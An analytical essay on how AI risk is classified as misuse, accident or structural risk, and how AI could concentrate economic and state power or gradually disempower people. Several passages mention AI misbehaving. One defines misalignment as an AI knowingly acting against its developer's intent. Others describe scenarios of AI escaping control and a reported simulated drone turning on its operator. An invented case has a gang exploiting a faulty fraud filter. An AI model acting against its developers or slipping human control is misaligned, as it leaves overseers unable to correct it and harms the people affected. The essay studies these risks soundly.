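# Accident, misuse and structural risk from AI, and where power concentration fits

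## Misuse, accident and structure: three perspectives on AI risk

Researchers and officials who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) usually divide its risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to do harm. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways nobody intended. In February 2019, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these two categories leave out a good deal, because a technology can also cause harm by changing the conditions under which people compete and make decisions. They called this third perspective structural. The term "structural risk" has since spread through writing on AI governance, the field concerned with the rules and institutions that steer how people build and use AI.

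Power concentration is hard to classify as misuse, accident or structural risk. It occurs when a few people, firms or states gain so much economic, political or military power that no one can check them. A general might deliberately use AI to take over a government. A company might come to dominate an economy just because its products improved faster than its rivals', although no one planned that result and every system worked as designed. Whether these two outcomes belong in the same category, and which one, depends on how the categories are defined, and writers have defined them in several ways.

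### The two familiar views

Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford. They wrote for Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Governments had by then adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, and the US Congress had just created a National Security Commission on AI. Many of these initiatives were tasked with reducing risks, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that officials would consider too narrow a range of problems and therefore too few solutions. They thought that dividing risks into misuse and accidents had become a prevailing approach, which they had seen in introductory discussions of AI and in comments by scholars and journalists.

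Their notion of misuse covers any unethical use, of which malicious use is only the clearest case. One of their examples is the deepfake, a realistic but synthetic photo, video or audio recording that someone could use for political disruption or automated phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). Another is a drone that navigates and recognises targets by itself, making it a mobile improvised bomb. People who think mainly about misuse stress that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same capability can help or harm depending on who holds it. They try to keep powerful capabilities away from unethical people, for instance by reviewing AI research before publication.

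Zwetsloot and Dafoe's standard example of an accident is a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. Analysts worry more about such failures as engineers build AI into vehicles and energy systems, and because it is hard to predict how complex, opaque learning systems will fail. The remedies are technical. Researchers try to make systems interpretable, so that humans can partly understand why they act as they do, and robust, so that errors or new circumstances do not cause catastrophic failure.

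This sense of "accident" came from machine learning researchers, who defined accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge, for example, when designers give a system the wrong objective function (the quantity it learns to maximise). They wanted to discuss practical engineering faults and thought extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines invited needless speculation. Some later writers use the word more narrowly. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), accidents are cases in which humans or AI systems cause harm without realising the consequences, and misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, is a separate category. Both would count as accidents under the 2019 definition, since in both the system does something its makers did not intend.

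Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered the misuse and accident perspectives valid but incomplete, because both tend to look only at the last step in the causal chain, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals. They argued that the chain is often much longer, which gives policymakers more places to intervene.

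### Structure and agency

The term "structural" comes from the distinction between agency and structure in the social sciences. Agency is people's capacity to make their own choices and act on them. Structure is the set of incentives, institutions and competitors around them, which makes some choices easy and others ruinous. Sociologists have long debated which explains more of human behaviour. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the vocabulary without entering that debate.

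In his introduction to *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum on the origins of the First World War by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, the Columbia political scientist Robert Jervis describes teaching the Prisoner's Dilemma on the first day of his introductory course. Two players must each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Most attentive students find this disturbing, and now and then one asks, "Who put the people in this situation?" That student is asking about structure. Cleverer players would still refuse, since refusing is the best move in a game played once, and a player who alone switched to cooperating would do even worse. Getting a better result therefore requires changing the game itself.

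Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example is also from 1914. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to cause and widen the war. Because train schedules interlocked, a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which left little room for half-measures while diplomats talked. No one misused the railways, and they worked as intended. The historian A. J. P. Taylor put this view in its strongest form, writing that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick's talk for the British National Archives, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*).

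Historians dispute this, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. Marc Trachtenberg, whose essay opens the forum that Jervis introduced, doubts that military machinery overwhelmed a political process that was heading towards an agreement, because the continental governments had given very little thought to what a settlement might contain. He adds that the slide towards war and the search for a way out were never separate, because the danger of war pushed governments to compromise. Dale Copeland, who replied to him, thinks that the exact order of the German and Russian mobilisations distracts from what each government wanted. In Copeland's reading, Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, since it might never get a better chance to fight before Russia grew too strong.

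If Copeland is right, 1914 is a poor example of structural risk, because one government with other aims could have kept the peace. Trachtenberg's doubts are less of a problem for the example, because he too explains the war by states reacting to one another and leaders making the best of bad situations. He rejects the railway timetables as the mechanism. Either way, the timetables would be weak support for the structural perspective. In a 2022 forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, the AI policy researchers Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone offer climate change as a less contested example. Burning fossil fuels changes the climate even though the engines work as intended and hardly anyone running them wishes to cause harm.

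### The counterfactual test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the structural perspective from the other two by asking what one would change under each. Under the misuse perspective, policy might change a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access to the technology. Under the accident perspective, an engineer could be more patient, competent or cautious. Both assume that a single agent could significantly reduce the chance of harm by behaving differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations no such agent exists. A test for this is whether the risk would stay about the same if one actor alone behaved differently.

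Incentives matter in both the misuse and structural perspectives. The difference is whether changing one actor's situation is enough to prevent the harm. A policy that makes one would-be criminal's plan less profitable therefore belongs to the misuse perspective.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare AI risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Clarke and Whittlestone explain that many hikers might set off the snow, so preventing the disaster would require stopping all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred hikers cross the slope in a day, each with an independent 1 percent chance of triggering an avalanche. The chance of an avalanche that day is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If one hiker stayed home, it would be 1 − 0.99^99, which is still about 63 percent. If a gentler slope cut each hiker's chance to 0.1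 percent, the total would fall to 1 − 0.999^100, a little under 10 percent.

If the hiker who triggered an avalanche had stayed at home, that avalanche would probably not have happened at that moment. But the counterfactual test concerns the level of risk, which one hiker's absence barely changes. Safety engineers draw a related line between a loss, such as a crash or an explosion, and a hazard, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defines as a system condition that exists before any loss and can lead to one. A steep slope under fresh snow is a hazard in this sense. People can find and remove a hazard before anyone gets hurt. However, a hazard may also be a technical flaw that a single firm could fix, in which case it would fail the counterfactual test.

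One actor's restraint can be useless because many others could cause the same harm, or because of competition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are only two players, and the one who holds back gains nothing and gives the other an advantage. Safer technology may be enough when many people could each cause the harm, as with the gentler slope, but when rivals punish restraint, somebody has to change the situation for all of them at once.

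The word "actor" in the test is ambiguous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car whose engineers had switched off the emergency brake under pressure to impress a new chief executive. That pressure was structural for an engineer, but the chief executive could have removed part of it by deciding differently. The same risk can therefore pass the test when one asks about an employee and fail it when one asks about the head of the firm, so any claim that a risk is structural should name the actors whose choices it holds fixed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also do not say how little the risk must change to count as "basically" unchanged. They offered the test as a way of directing attention, and it works better for that than for measuring risk.

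### Two questions about AI, and a different set of remedies

The structural perspective on AI risk covers both how AI affects structure and how structure affects AI. The first includes whether AI could pressure even competent, well-meaning decision-makers into costly or risky choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest several ways a technology might do this. It may blur the line between attack and defence, making aggressive actors harder to tell from defensive ones. It may create dual-use capabilities that spread easily, or increase uncertainty and misunderstanding. It may also introduce a new trade-off between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance, or make a competition look winner-take-all. Their best-developed case is nuclear deterrence, where AI that helped one state find another's hidden missiles could push both towards striking early in a crisis, even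 if no AI system took part in the fighting.

The other question is how structure affects AI, or whether existing political, social and economic conditions cause risks that look at first like straightforward accidents or misuse. Their example is the Uber crash, which commentators first blamed on the car's vision system. Only later investigation revealed the disabled brake and the pressures behind it.

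Because Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace risks further back, they want to involve more kinds of experts. Those who study misuse learn from other dual-use fields such as biotechnology, and those who study accidents turn to engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would add social scientists and historians, many of whom study how climate change, segregation or war can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. The two also ask for more work on shared norms and institutions, since no company or country can remove a collective pressure alone. They say this requires the parties to define the problem in roughly the same way, agree on where to draw lines, have the technical means to monitor those lines, and be able to punish violations credibly. Even then, success is uncertain. They cite two agreements as evidence that it is possible: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited US and Soviet missile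 defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### How much the structural view claims

Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the modest claim that analysts should "complement" their focus on misuse and accidents with a structural perspective. They write that many of the risks from AI have structural causes, but they never say that structure matters more than malice or malfunction, and their argument doesn't require it. They support their claim with illustrations, some of which they call uncertain, but a few good illustrations are enough to show that a perspective is worth adding.

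In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI safety researcher David Krueger says he thinks the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, is structural, like climate change. He argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little extra risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He expects negligent deployment by default wherever a technology can seriously harm outsiders and no regulation prevents it. He notes that even the best-known scenarios of AI escaping control are full of races and of teams that talk themselves into cutting corners, so he warns against treating "structural" as a synonym for "not caused by out-of-control AI". He mainly objects to treating misuse and accident as the only two categories,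 though he also thinks the word "accident" excuses developers too easily.

Krueger describes a plausible mechanism, but his "large majority" is a judgment made in a short post. He gives no estimate or calculation that readers could check if they put more weight on a deliberate attack, or on a technical failure that even a careful developer would miss.

In the June 2024 abstract of *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kyle Kilian, a researcher at the Transformative Futures Institute, described the more direct threats and the larger social system as influencing one another, without ranking them. In his May 2025 revision, he posits that the interaction of technology and society, as in geopolitical races, is "a more pressing and near-term challenge to international security" than bad actors and accidents, though he calls work on those vital. Kilian compares urgency within international security, whereas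 Krueger compares shares of existential risk, so a reader could accept either claim and reject the other.

Kilian opens with a story from May 2023, when a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI-enabled drone turned on its own operator. Reports of rogue military AI filled the press until the Air Force explained that the simulation had been a thought experiment. Kilian thinks vivid failures and attacks hold public attention in a way that slow changes in trust, power and incentives do not. He sorts these slower changes into three groups: structural causes that precede an AI hazard, AI systems that precede a social harm, and feedback loops in which each worsens the other. This classification helps readers trace causes, but it does not establish that the slower changes are more pressing than failures and attacks. Kilian proposes simulations and scenario exercises to study how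 the causes interact, so the ranking is best read as a hypothesis.

More recently, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applied the structural perspective within single organisations. It argues, by analogy with three historical technological disasters, that organisations building AI may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice" but through the dynamics that preceded those disasters, even while completing every safety procedure. The analogy supports only the possibility of such drift.

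### Perspective or category

By 2022 people were treating "structural risk" as a category of risks that could be counted. Clarke and Whittlestone had seen the phrase used for several different ideas and had become confused themselves about where the category ended. They argued that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, by examining how incentives make harmful actions more likely, even from competent people with good intentions. There is no fixed list of structural risks, and a risk can still be an accident or a misuse after someone has looked at its structural causes.

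Clarke and Whittlestone argue that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, or how much priority structural risk should get, because every risk can be analysed structurally. It does make sense to ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing the incentives behind it would reduce that risk compared with other measures. Krueger recommends their post as a good primer in the same message in which he says that most existential risk is structural. On the most charitable reading, he means that structural causes matter a great deal in most scenarios that could end in catastrophe, which is compatible with their argument. Kilian cites Clarke for the perspective view in one place, but elsewhere lists him with Krueger among those who hold that most AI risks are inherently structural, a claim that Clarke and Whittlestone's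 argument rules out.

Clarke and Whittlestone still find it useful to distinguish AI risks with structural causes from risks that AI helps to cause but whose immediate harm need not involve AI, such as monopolies that form because AI favours large firms. Both groups overlap with misuse and accident, but some cases are neither. In one set of scenarios, competent and well-meaning organisations hand over more and more control to AI systems because that is the only way to stay competitive, and humans gradually lose control of the future. Clarke and Whittlestone also allow writers to define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, provided they state this definition and accept that the boundary will be vague.

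Other writers treat the three as separate categories anyway. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks as kinds of risk, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the counterfactual test to set the boundary of a category. Separate categories help a laboratory decide which team works on what, but a harm with several causes gets filed under only one of them.

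An invented case shows how one harm can involve misuse, accident and structure at once. Suppose a company racing a rival releases a language model, an AI system that writes text, a month before its testers wanted. The filter that should refuse requests for help with fraud has an undetected fault and fails in several languages. A criminal gang finds the fault and uses the model to write thousands of convincing messages that appear to come from a bank, and customers lose their savings. The gang misused the model. The filter's failure was an accident in the 2019 sense, because nobody intended it to behave that way. The early release had a structural cause, because the company would have lost customers by waiting.

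Each perspective helps identify a change worth making. Arresting the gang would have prevented this fraud, but other gangs could find the same fault, so the risk would barely fall. Repairing the filter would have protected customers from every gang that relied on the fault, a large benefit that a purely structural account might leave out. If the company had waited the extra month, its testers might have caught the problem. But if the rival was releasing an equally rushed model, the criminals would probably have used that one instead. A rule requiring both companies to finish testing before release would have dealt with the race, but not with a fault that careful testing also misses.

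The structural share of the loss can't be expressed as a meaningful percentage. The gang, the fault and the haste were all necessary for this fraud, so the whole loss could be attributed to each of them, and the shares would add up to 300 percent. Clarke later wrote in a comment under the post that when things go wrong, the cause can be malintent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of them. He said one could label each case by whichever was mostly to blame, but that it is unclear what "mostly" means.

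## How AI changes society's incentives, and how firms or states could come to dominate

In the invented fraud case, competition hurried a company into releasing its model. AI can also change competitors' incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of this is nuclear war, and they mention markets only in passing. But the same reasoning can explain how one firm or state might come to dominate, and later writers have worked out many of the steps.

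### The nuclear and cyber examples

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A government will hesitate to launch a nuclear attack if it expects the victim to have enough surviving weapons to strike back. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. States protect it by putting missiles on submarines, moving others around on land, and guarding the command systems that would pass on the order to fire.

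AI, together with other new technologies, could help a state collect and process much more data about where its rival's forces are. With enough data, it might track missiles, submarines and command systems closely enough to destroy them in one attack. The rival could then no longer count on retaliating, so in a crisis it would feel pressure to escalate first, while it still had weapons to use, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have raised the risk of war by changing the situation leaders faced.

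A hypothetical example shows how quickly a deterrent could weaken. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea, and its rival has a 50 percent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 percent. If better tracking raises the rival's chance to 90 percent per submarine, the chance of a survivor falls to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, and at 95 percent it falls to about 40 percent. Gains in tracking therefore barely weaken the deterrent until the rival can already sink most of the fleet. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, since one breakthrough could expose the whole fleet and one flaw in the rival's software could save it.

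The threatened state would not know how well the tracking system works, so it would act on what it feared. A system that works badly could therefore raise the risk of war nearly as much as one that works well, as long as the threatened state believes it works.

Whether this example passes the counterfactual test depends on whose behaviour one changes. A calmer leader in the threatened state would still have vulnerable submarines. If the other state chose not to build the tracking system, its rival's forces would be safe, but its own would be exposed if the rival built one. Both would have to hold back, and each would need a way to check that the other had. The threatened state could also try to build quieter submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is.

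Their cyber example is similar. Governments already feel pressure to break into one another's networks before a crisis and to escalate quickly once it starts, which scholars call the cybersecurity dilemma. That pressure would grow if AI helped attackers more than defenders, as many analysts worry it will, though it is not obvious that it will. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Anthropic's partners had used the model to find and fix flaws before the public release. Each fix helps defenders, but until a flaw is fixed, anyone with a comparable model can look for it.

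### Dominance in 2019 and 2020

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote very little about dominance. They mention monopoly only in a list of three harms outside security that other researchers had linked to AI through what the two would call structural mechanisms. Markets could become monopolistic if AI brings increasing returns to scale and so favours big companies, workers could be displaced if AI makes it more attractive to replace labour with capital, and privacy could erode if AI makes data easier to collect, distribute and sell. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask about winner-take-all competition, but their question concerns how contestants behave when they think only one of them can win. They do not address what the winner does afterwards, and they do not mention authoritarian rule.

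Dafoe went further in a 2020 essay on AI governance. Many of his readers cared most about the very long-term future and pictured the danger as a single superintelligent machine. He asked them to also think of AI as a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, which changes society through many ordinary uses. He illustrated the structural perspective with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare and strategic bombing as well as climate change.

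Dafoe thought that AI could shrink labour's share of the value an economy produces, make surveillance and repression cheaper for the authorities, and concentrate global markets among fewer sellers. He described how global winner-take-all markets, technology that displaces workers, and authoritarian surveillance and control could make the world much more unequal, undemocratic and inhospitable to human labour. In the extreme case, he wrote, the result could be "robust totalitarianism", possibly on a global scale. He thought that bad values could become permanent, and that governments could become less competent and so handle other dangers worse.

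Two of these processes were listed as separate harms in 2019, and the third is closely related to privacy erosion. In 2020 Dafoe combined them into a political outcome, which he counted among the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe or make one more likely. He gave no probabilities and did not work out the mechanisms in detail, since his main subject was how the field of AI governance should grow.

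He also pointed out that a shift in power can be dangerous before anyone dominates. A state that expects a rival to overtake it cannot rely on the rival's promises, because the rival will be able to break them once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight early. In Copeland's reading, Germany did this in 1914 because it feared Russia's growing strength. If AI seemed likely to give one state a lasting lead, its rivals might have a reason to attack before it gained that lead.

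### Increasing returns and the dominant firm

Training a large AI model has a high one-time cost, but serving each additional user costs little. If F is the cost of training, c the cost of serving one user and n the number of users, the average cost per user is F/n + c, which falls as n grows.

Suppose, using invented figures, that training a model costs 1 billion dollars and serving it costs 1 dollar a user. A firm with 100 million users has an average cost of 11 dollars a user, and a firm with 1 billion users has an average cost of 2 dollars. At a price of 3 dollars, the larger firm makes a profit of 1 billion dollars and the smaller one loses 800 million. The larger firm can spend its profit on a better model, which attracts more users and widens the gap. This can happen without anyone cheating, because customers choose the better product at the same price and the firm does what its shareholders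 expect. If the leader decided not to grow, a competitor would face the same costs and could grow in its place, so the tendency towards large firms passes the counterfactual test.

The strength of this tendency depends on how large training costs are relative to serving costs. Suppose instead that training costs 100 million dollars and serving costs 10 dollars a user. The firm with 100 million users still has an average cost of 11 dollars a user, but the firm with 1 billion users now has an average cost of 10.10 dollars. A smaller competitor could overcome that 90-cent difference by offering something its customers like better.

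Increasing returns may also leave room for several firms. With the original figures, a firm that charges 3 dollars breaks even at 500 million users. If 4 billion people will pay that price, the market can support eight firms. If training costs rise to 4 billion dollars, a firm needs 2 billion users to break even, and the market can support only two. Rising training costs will therefore drive out competitors unless revenue rises too.

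Companies that only use AI may also gain from size. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with human experts, who need years of training and cannot be copied. A company that relies on AI can run more copies for the price of the computing, keep them working around the clock and update them all together, which gives investors a reason to move money to such companies. If AI also cut the cost of hiring and managing people, which rises as a company grows, it would remove one of the usual limits on company size.

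Open-weight models have the opposite effect. Their developers publish the trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone with enough computers can run the model. In the original illustration, a competitor that adopts such a model pays nothing for training and 1 dollar to serve each user, whether it has a million users or a billion. The leader can then recover its training costs only if its model is noticeably better than the free one.

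### Why a state might need its citizens less

Dafoe named authoritarian surveillance as a danger but did not explain why AI would favour authoritarian rule. Kulveit and colleagues supply a mechanism. Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police. This dependence gives citizens some influence even where they have no vote. Following the social scientist Charles Tilly, they argue that states became more responsive largely because they needed people's cooperation. Governments had reasons to build schools and extend political rights because economic competition required educated workers and armies needed motivated recruits.

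AI could reduce this dependence in several ways. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing their profits and would lose less revenue when its citizens were poor, badly educated or on strike. Soldiers and police officers come from the population they control, and they can refuse to fire on it or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Autonomous weapons under central control would do neither. AI officials would not build up independent power bases or object to policies for moral reasons. Computers would do most of the surveillance that once required many informers and clerks, and a government might be able to predict protests and stop them before they put any pressure on it.

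Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Such a government hardly needs to tax its citizens, who then take less part in politics, and it can use the money to keep the army and the social elite loyal. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions matter a good deal. Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, officials and workers, though, and AI could reduce that need too, so oil wealth is a mild version of the change Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

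No ruler has to plan any of this. A finance ministry automates the tax office to save money, and a general automates border patrols to keep soldiers out of danger. Governments also compete, and one that insists on human soldiers and planners may fall behind one that does not. Competition explains autonomous weapons better than it explains domestic surveillance. A government that alone gave up autonomous weapons might become weaker than its neighbours, but one that declined to watch its own citizens would usually lose much less, and its decision would make a large difference to them. Domestic surveillance therefore often fails the counterfactual test, at least when the test is applied to the government rather than to a single official. A leader who uses these tools to take power does so by choice, so a planned takeover needs a different explanation from a gradual shift in power.

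### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports

The clearest sign of concentration is the largest companies' spending on infrastructure. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest networks of data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had quadrupled their capital expenditure since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. That is growth of more than 50 percent a year. The fixed cost in the illustration is rising fast, and fewer and fewer companies can afford it.

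Capital expenditure does not measure market share, however. Several companies increased their spending together, so the total does not show that any one of them is pulling ahead, and some of the money pays for computing that has little to do with AI. Some hyperscalers also rent computers to other model developers, so power could concentrate among the owners of data centres while the developers who rent from them keep overtaking one another.

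In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the concentration of power over AI is already political. He writes that seven large US technology companies and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research, backed by banks, investors and government agencies. He sees a parallel in China, where the state is putting vast resources into AI. If he is right, a dominant firm and a dominant state could emerge together, each relying on the other. But he overstates how tightly these corporations control the research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built models that led the field, and neither is among the companies he names, although he notes that technology companies helped to fund OpenAI.

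Leads in AI capability have been short. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one measure, for roughly a year after its release. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead has since changed hands 17 times, according to an Epoch AI count reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in the summer of 2026. Half of the leading models stayed on top for about seven weeks or less. The longest lead since GPT-4's, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Leads would probably be getting longer if the technology were already tipping the market towards one developer.

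The figure of 17 overstates how often one firm has overtaken another, because Epoch AI's list of record holders includes successive models from the same company, such as OpenAI's o1-mini and o1. Some changes are also too small to be certain. The 90 percent confidence interval for o1 (140.92 to 143.72 points) overlaps with that of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.62 to 147.29), which took the record in March 2025. Even allowing for such cases, no model since GPT-4 has kept its lead for nearly a year.

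Free alternatives have stayed fairly close behind as well. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, compared with Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Measured in points, the lag looks longer, because Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, gives a range of three to seven months on the same index since the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. It cautions that these tests run models in simple standard set-ups, whereas developers train them to work with particular coding tools. The true lag could also be longer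 if companies keep their best models to themselves.

Whichever figure is right, a leader has only a few months to charge for new abilities before someone else offers them free. This weakens the argument that training costs alone could sustain a monopoly. A lasting monopoly could still be built on distribution, customer data or ownership of data centres, none of which the index measures. Past changes of lead also can't show what would happen if AI systems began to do most AI research. A few months' advantage might then let the leader advance so fast that nobody caught up.

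The same index shows a different pattern for states. Since 2023, every model at the frontier has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The lead has passed repeatedly between American companies, but competition among them would not reassure someone worried about American dominance. But seven months is a modest lead, and a lead in model quality does not automatically give a state control over others.

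Open-weight models limit what a monopolist can charge, but they may also help a repressive government. Such a government can monitor its citizens' messages with a downloaded model that is several months old, rather than the best available. Epoch AI's figures do not cover surveillance or how many soldiers and officials AI has replaced, so they are much better evidence about whether a firm could come to dominate than about whether a state could.

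### Losing influence without a plotter

Both paths leave somebody in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could go further, until people in general no longer have real influence over the economy, the state or culture. They call this gradual disempowerment, in contrast to scenarios in which an AI system suddenly seizes control.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why the economy and the state serve people as well as they do. Part of their answer is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other part is that the systems need people's work and thinking. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of economic output, and labour has received about 60 percent of output for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think this second, implicit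 kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

If AI does the work, people lose the implicit influence they had because their work was needed. Their deliberate influence weakens too, since employers have little reason to fear a strike by workers they don't need. Competition speeds this up, as in the scenarios Clarke and Whittlestone mention, where organisations cede control to AI to keep up. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which brings the change sooner. Culture loses a safeguard as well. Beliefs that badly harmed the people who held them used to disappear when their communities failed, but ideas that spread among AI systems would not depend on human survival.

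Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed the profits from AI and paid everyone an income, this would only shift the problem, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They also suggest limits on what AI systems may decide or own, but they expect such limits to be stopgaps. The more value companies lose to a limit, the more reason they have to get round it, and countries that adopt it alone fall behind the others. This account doesn't require any person or AI to scheme, only that companies lobby against regulation and states compete in research, as they do already. It is therefore a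 purer example of structural risk than the railways of 1914, where one government may have wanted the war.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that these pressures are real but expects them to end in power concentration. His main objection is that people will still own the capital, so if wages disappear, income will go to the human owners of companies and machines. AI systems that did earn wages might compete until they could barely cover their own running costs, and governments could tax whatever was left. Ownership is very unequal, so the effect on most people could still be severe.

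Suppose wages make up 60 of every 100 dollars of income and capital income makes up the other 40. If the richest tenth of households receive 30 percent of wages and 70 percent of capital income, they receive 18 + 28 = 46 dollars. If all income came from capital and ownership stayed the same, they would receive 70.

Davidson doubts that the people at the top would lose control as well. A few dozen people run the leading companies and governments, and he sees no reason why they would compete so fiercely that they ruined themselves if truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them coordinate. He guesses that a scenario where developers solve alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) but everyone still loses power is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He wrote these rough notes after a couple of days with the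 paper, and he doesn't derive the number from anything.

Defenders of the paper answer that ownership on paper can outlast control. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Critics of this comparison point out that English kings gave up their power after civil war, an execution and a revolution, so the change was neither gradual nor peaceful. Another reply is that owning capital is a weaker protection than it seems in a world where most people can no longer sell their labour. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income if the state takes them. This reply supports Davidson's conclusion more than it weakens it, because the people closest to the state would be the last to lose their property.

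Much of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the story either end in power concentration or require AI systems that fail to serve people's interests. The paper's defenders think the story needs only AI systems that do what their developers want, because developers largely want to stay ahead. An AI system that faithfully helps a company beat its competitors is aligned with the company, and the harm comes from the competition. If such a system counts as misaligned, Davidson's claim is nearly true by definition. Otherwise, the paper describes a risk that better engineering alone would not remove.

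They also disagree about timing. Davidson thinks society can deal with these problems as they appear, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it, whereas a coup may be over before anyone can respond. Kulveit and colleagues think the process weakens society's ability to respond, so people should act while employers, armies and governments still need them. A clear warning might come only after that point.

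Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of the paper, suggesting that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. The aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. However, aristocrats lost their privileges to other people and could go on living among them under the same laws. The comparison therefore fits the relative version of the scenario better than the absolute version, in which people would lose the ability to meet their basic needs and it is not clear who would gain.

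Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and that they picture a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects mobilisation and counter-mobilisation, differences between countries, and reversals. Expectations alone can have large effects, as when depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He therefore thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

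The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues explain why they expect boycotts, protests and regulation each to lose force. But they only assert that these responses will weaken faster than people can use them. Jedlička does not show that opposition would succeed, either. Mass protests against automation might slow it down, or they might frighten a government into buying a surveillance system it had put off.

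## How competition shapes the AI that gets built, and what changes when few compete

Competition also affects how carefully developers build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

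### What went wrong in Tempe

When the two wrote in February 2019, the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, were still preliminary. According to Fortune (2018), the NTSB had found that the car's sensors picked up Herzberg about six seconds before impact but that its automatic braking was disabled. Employees then told Business Insider that the self-driving unit had turned off the emergency braking partly to impress Dara Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive, who was due to ride in one of the cars around April. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reports that a leaked email had alerted top management to frequent accidents involving the test cars.

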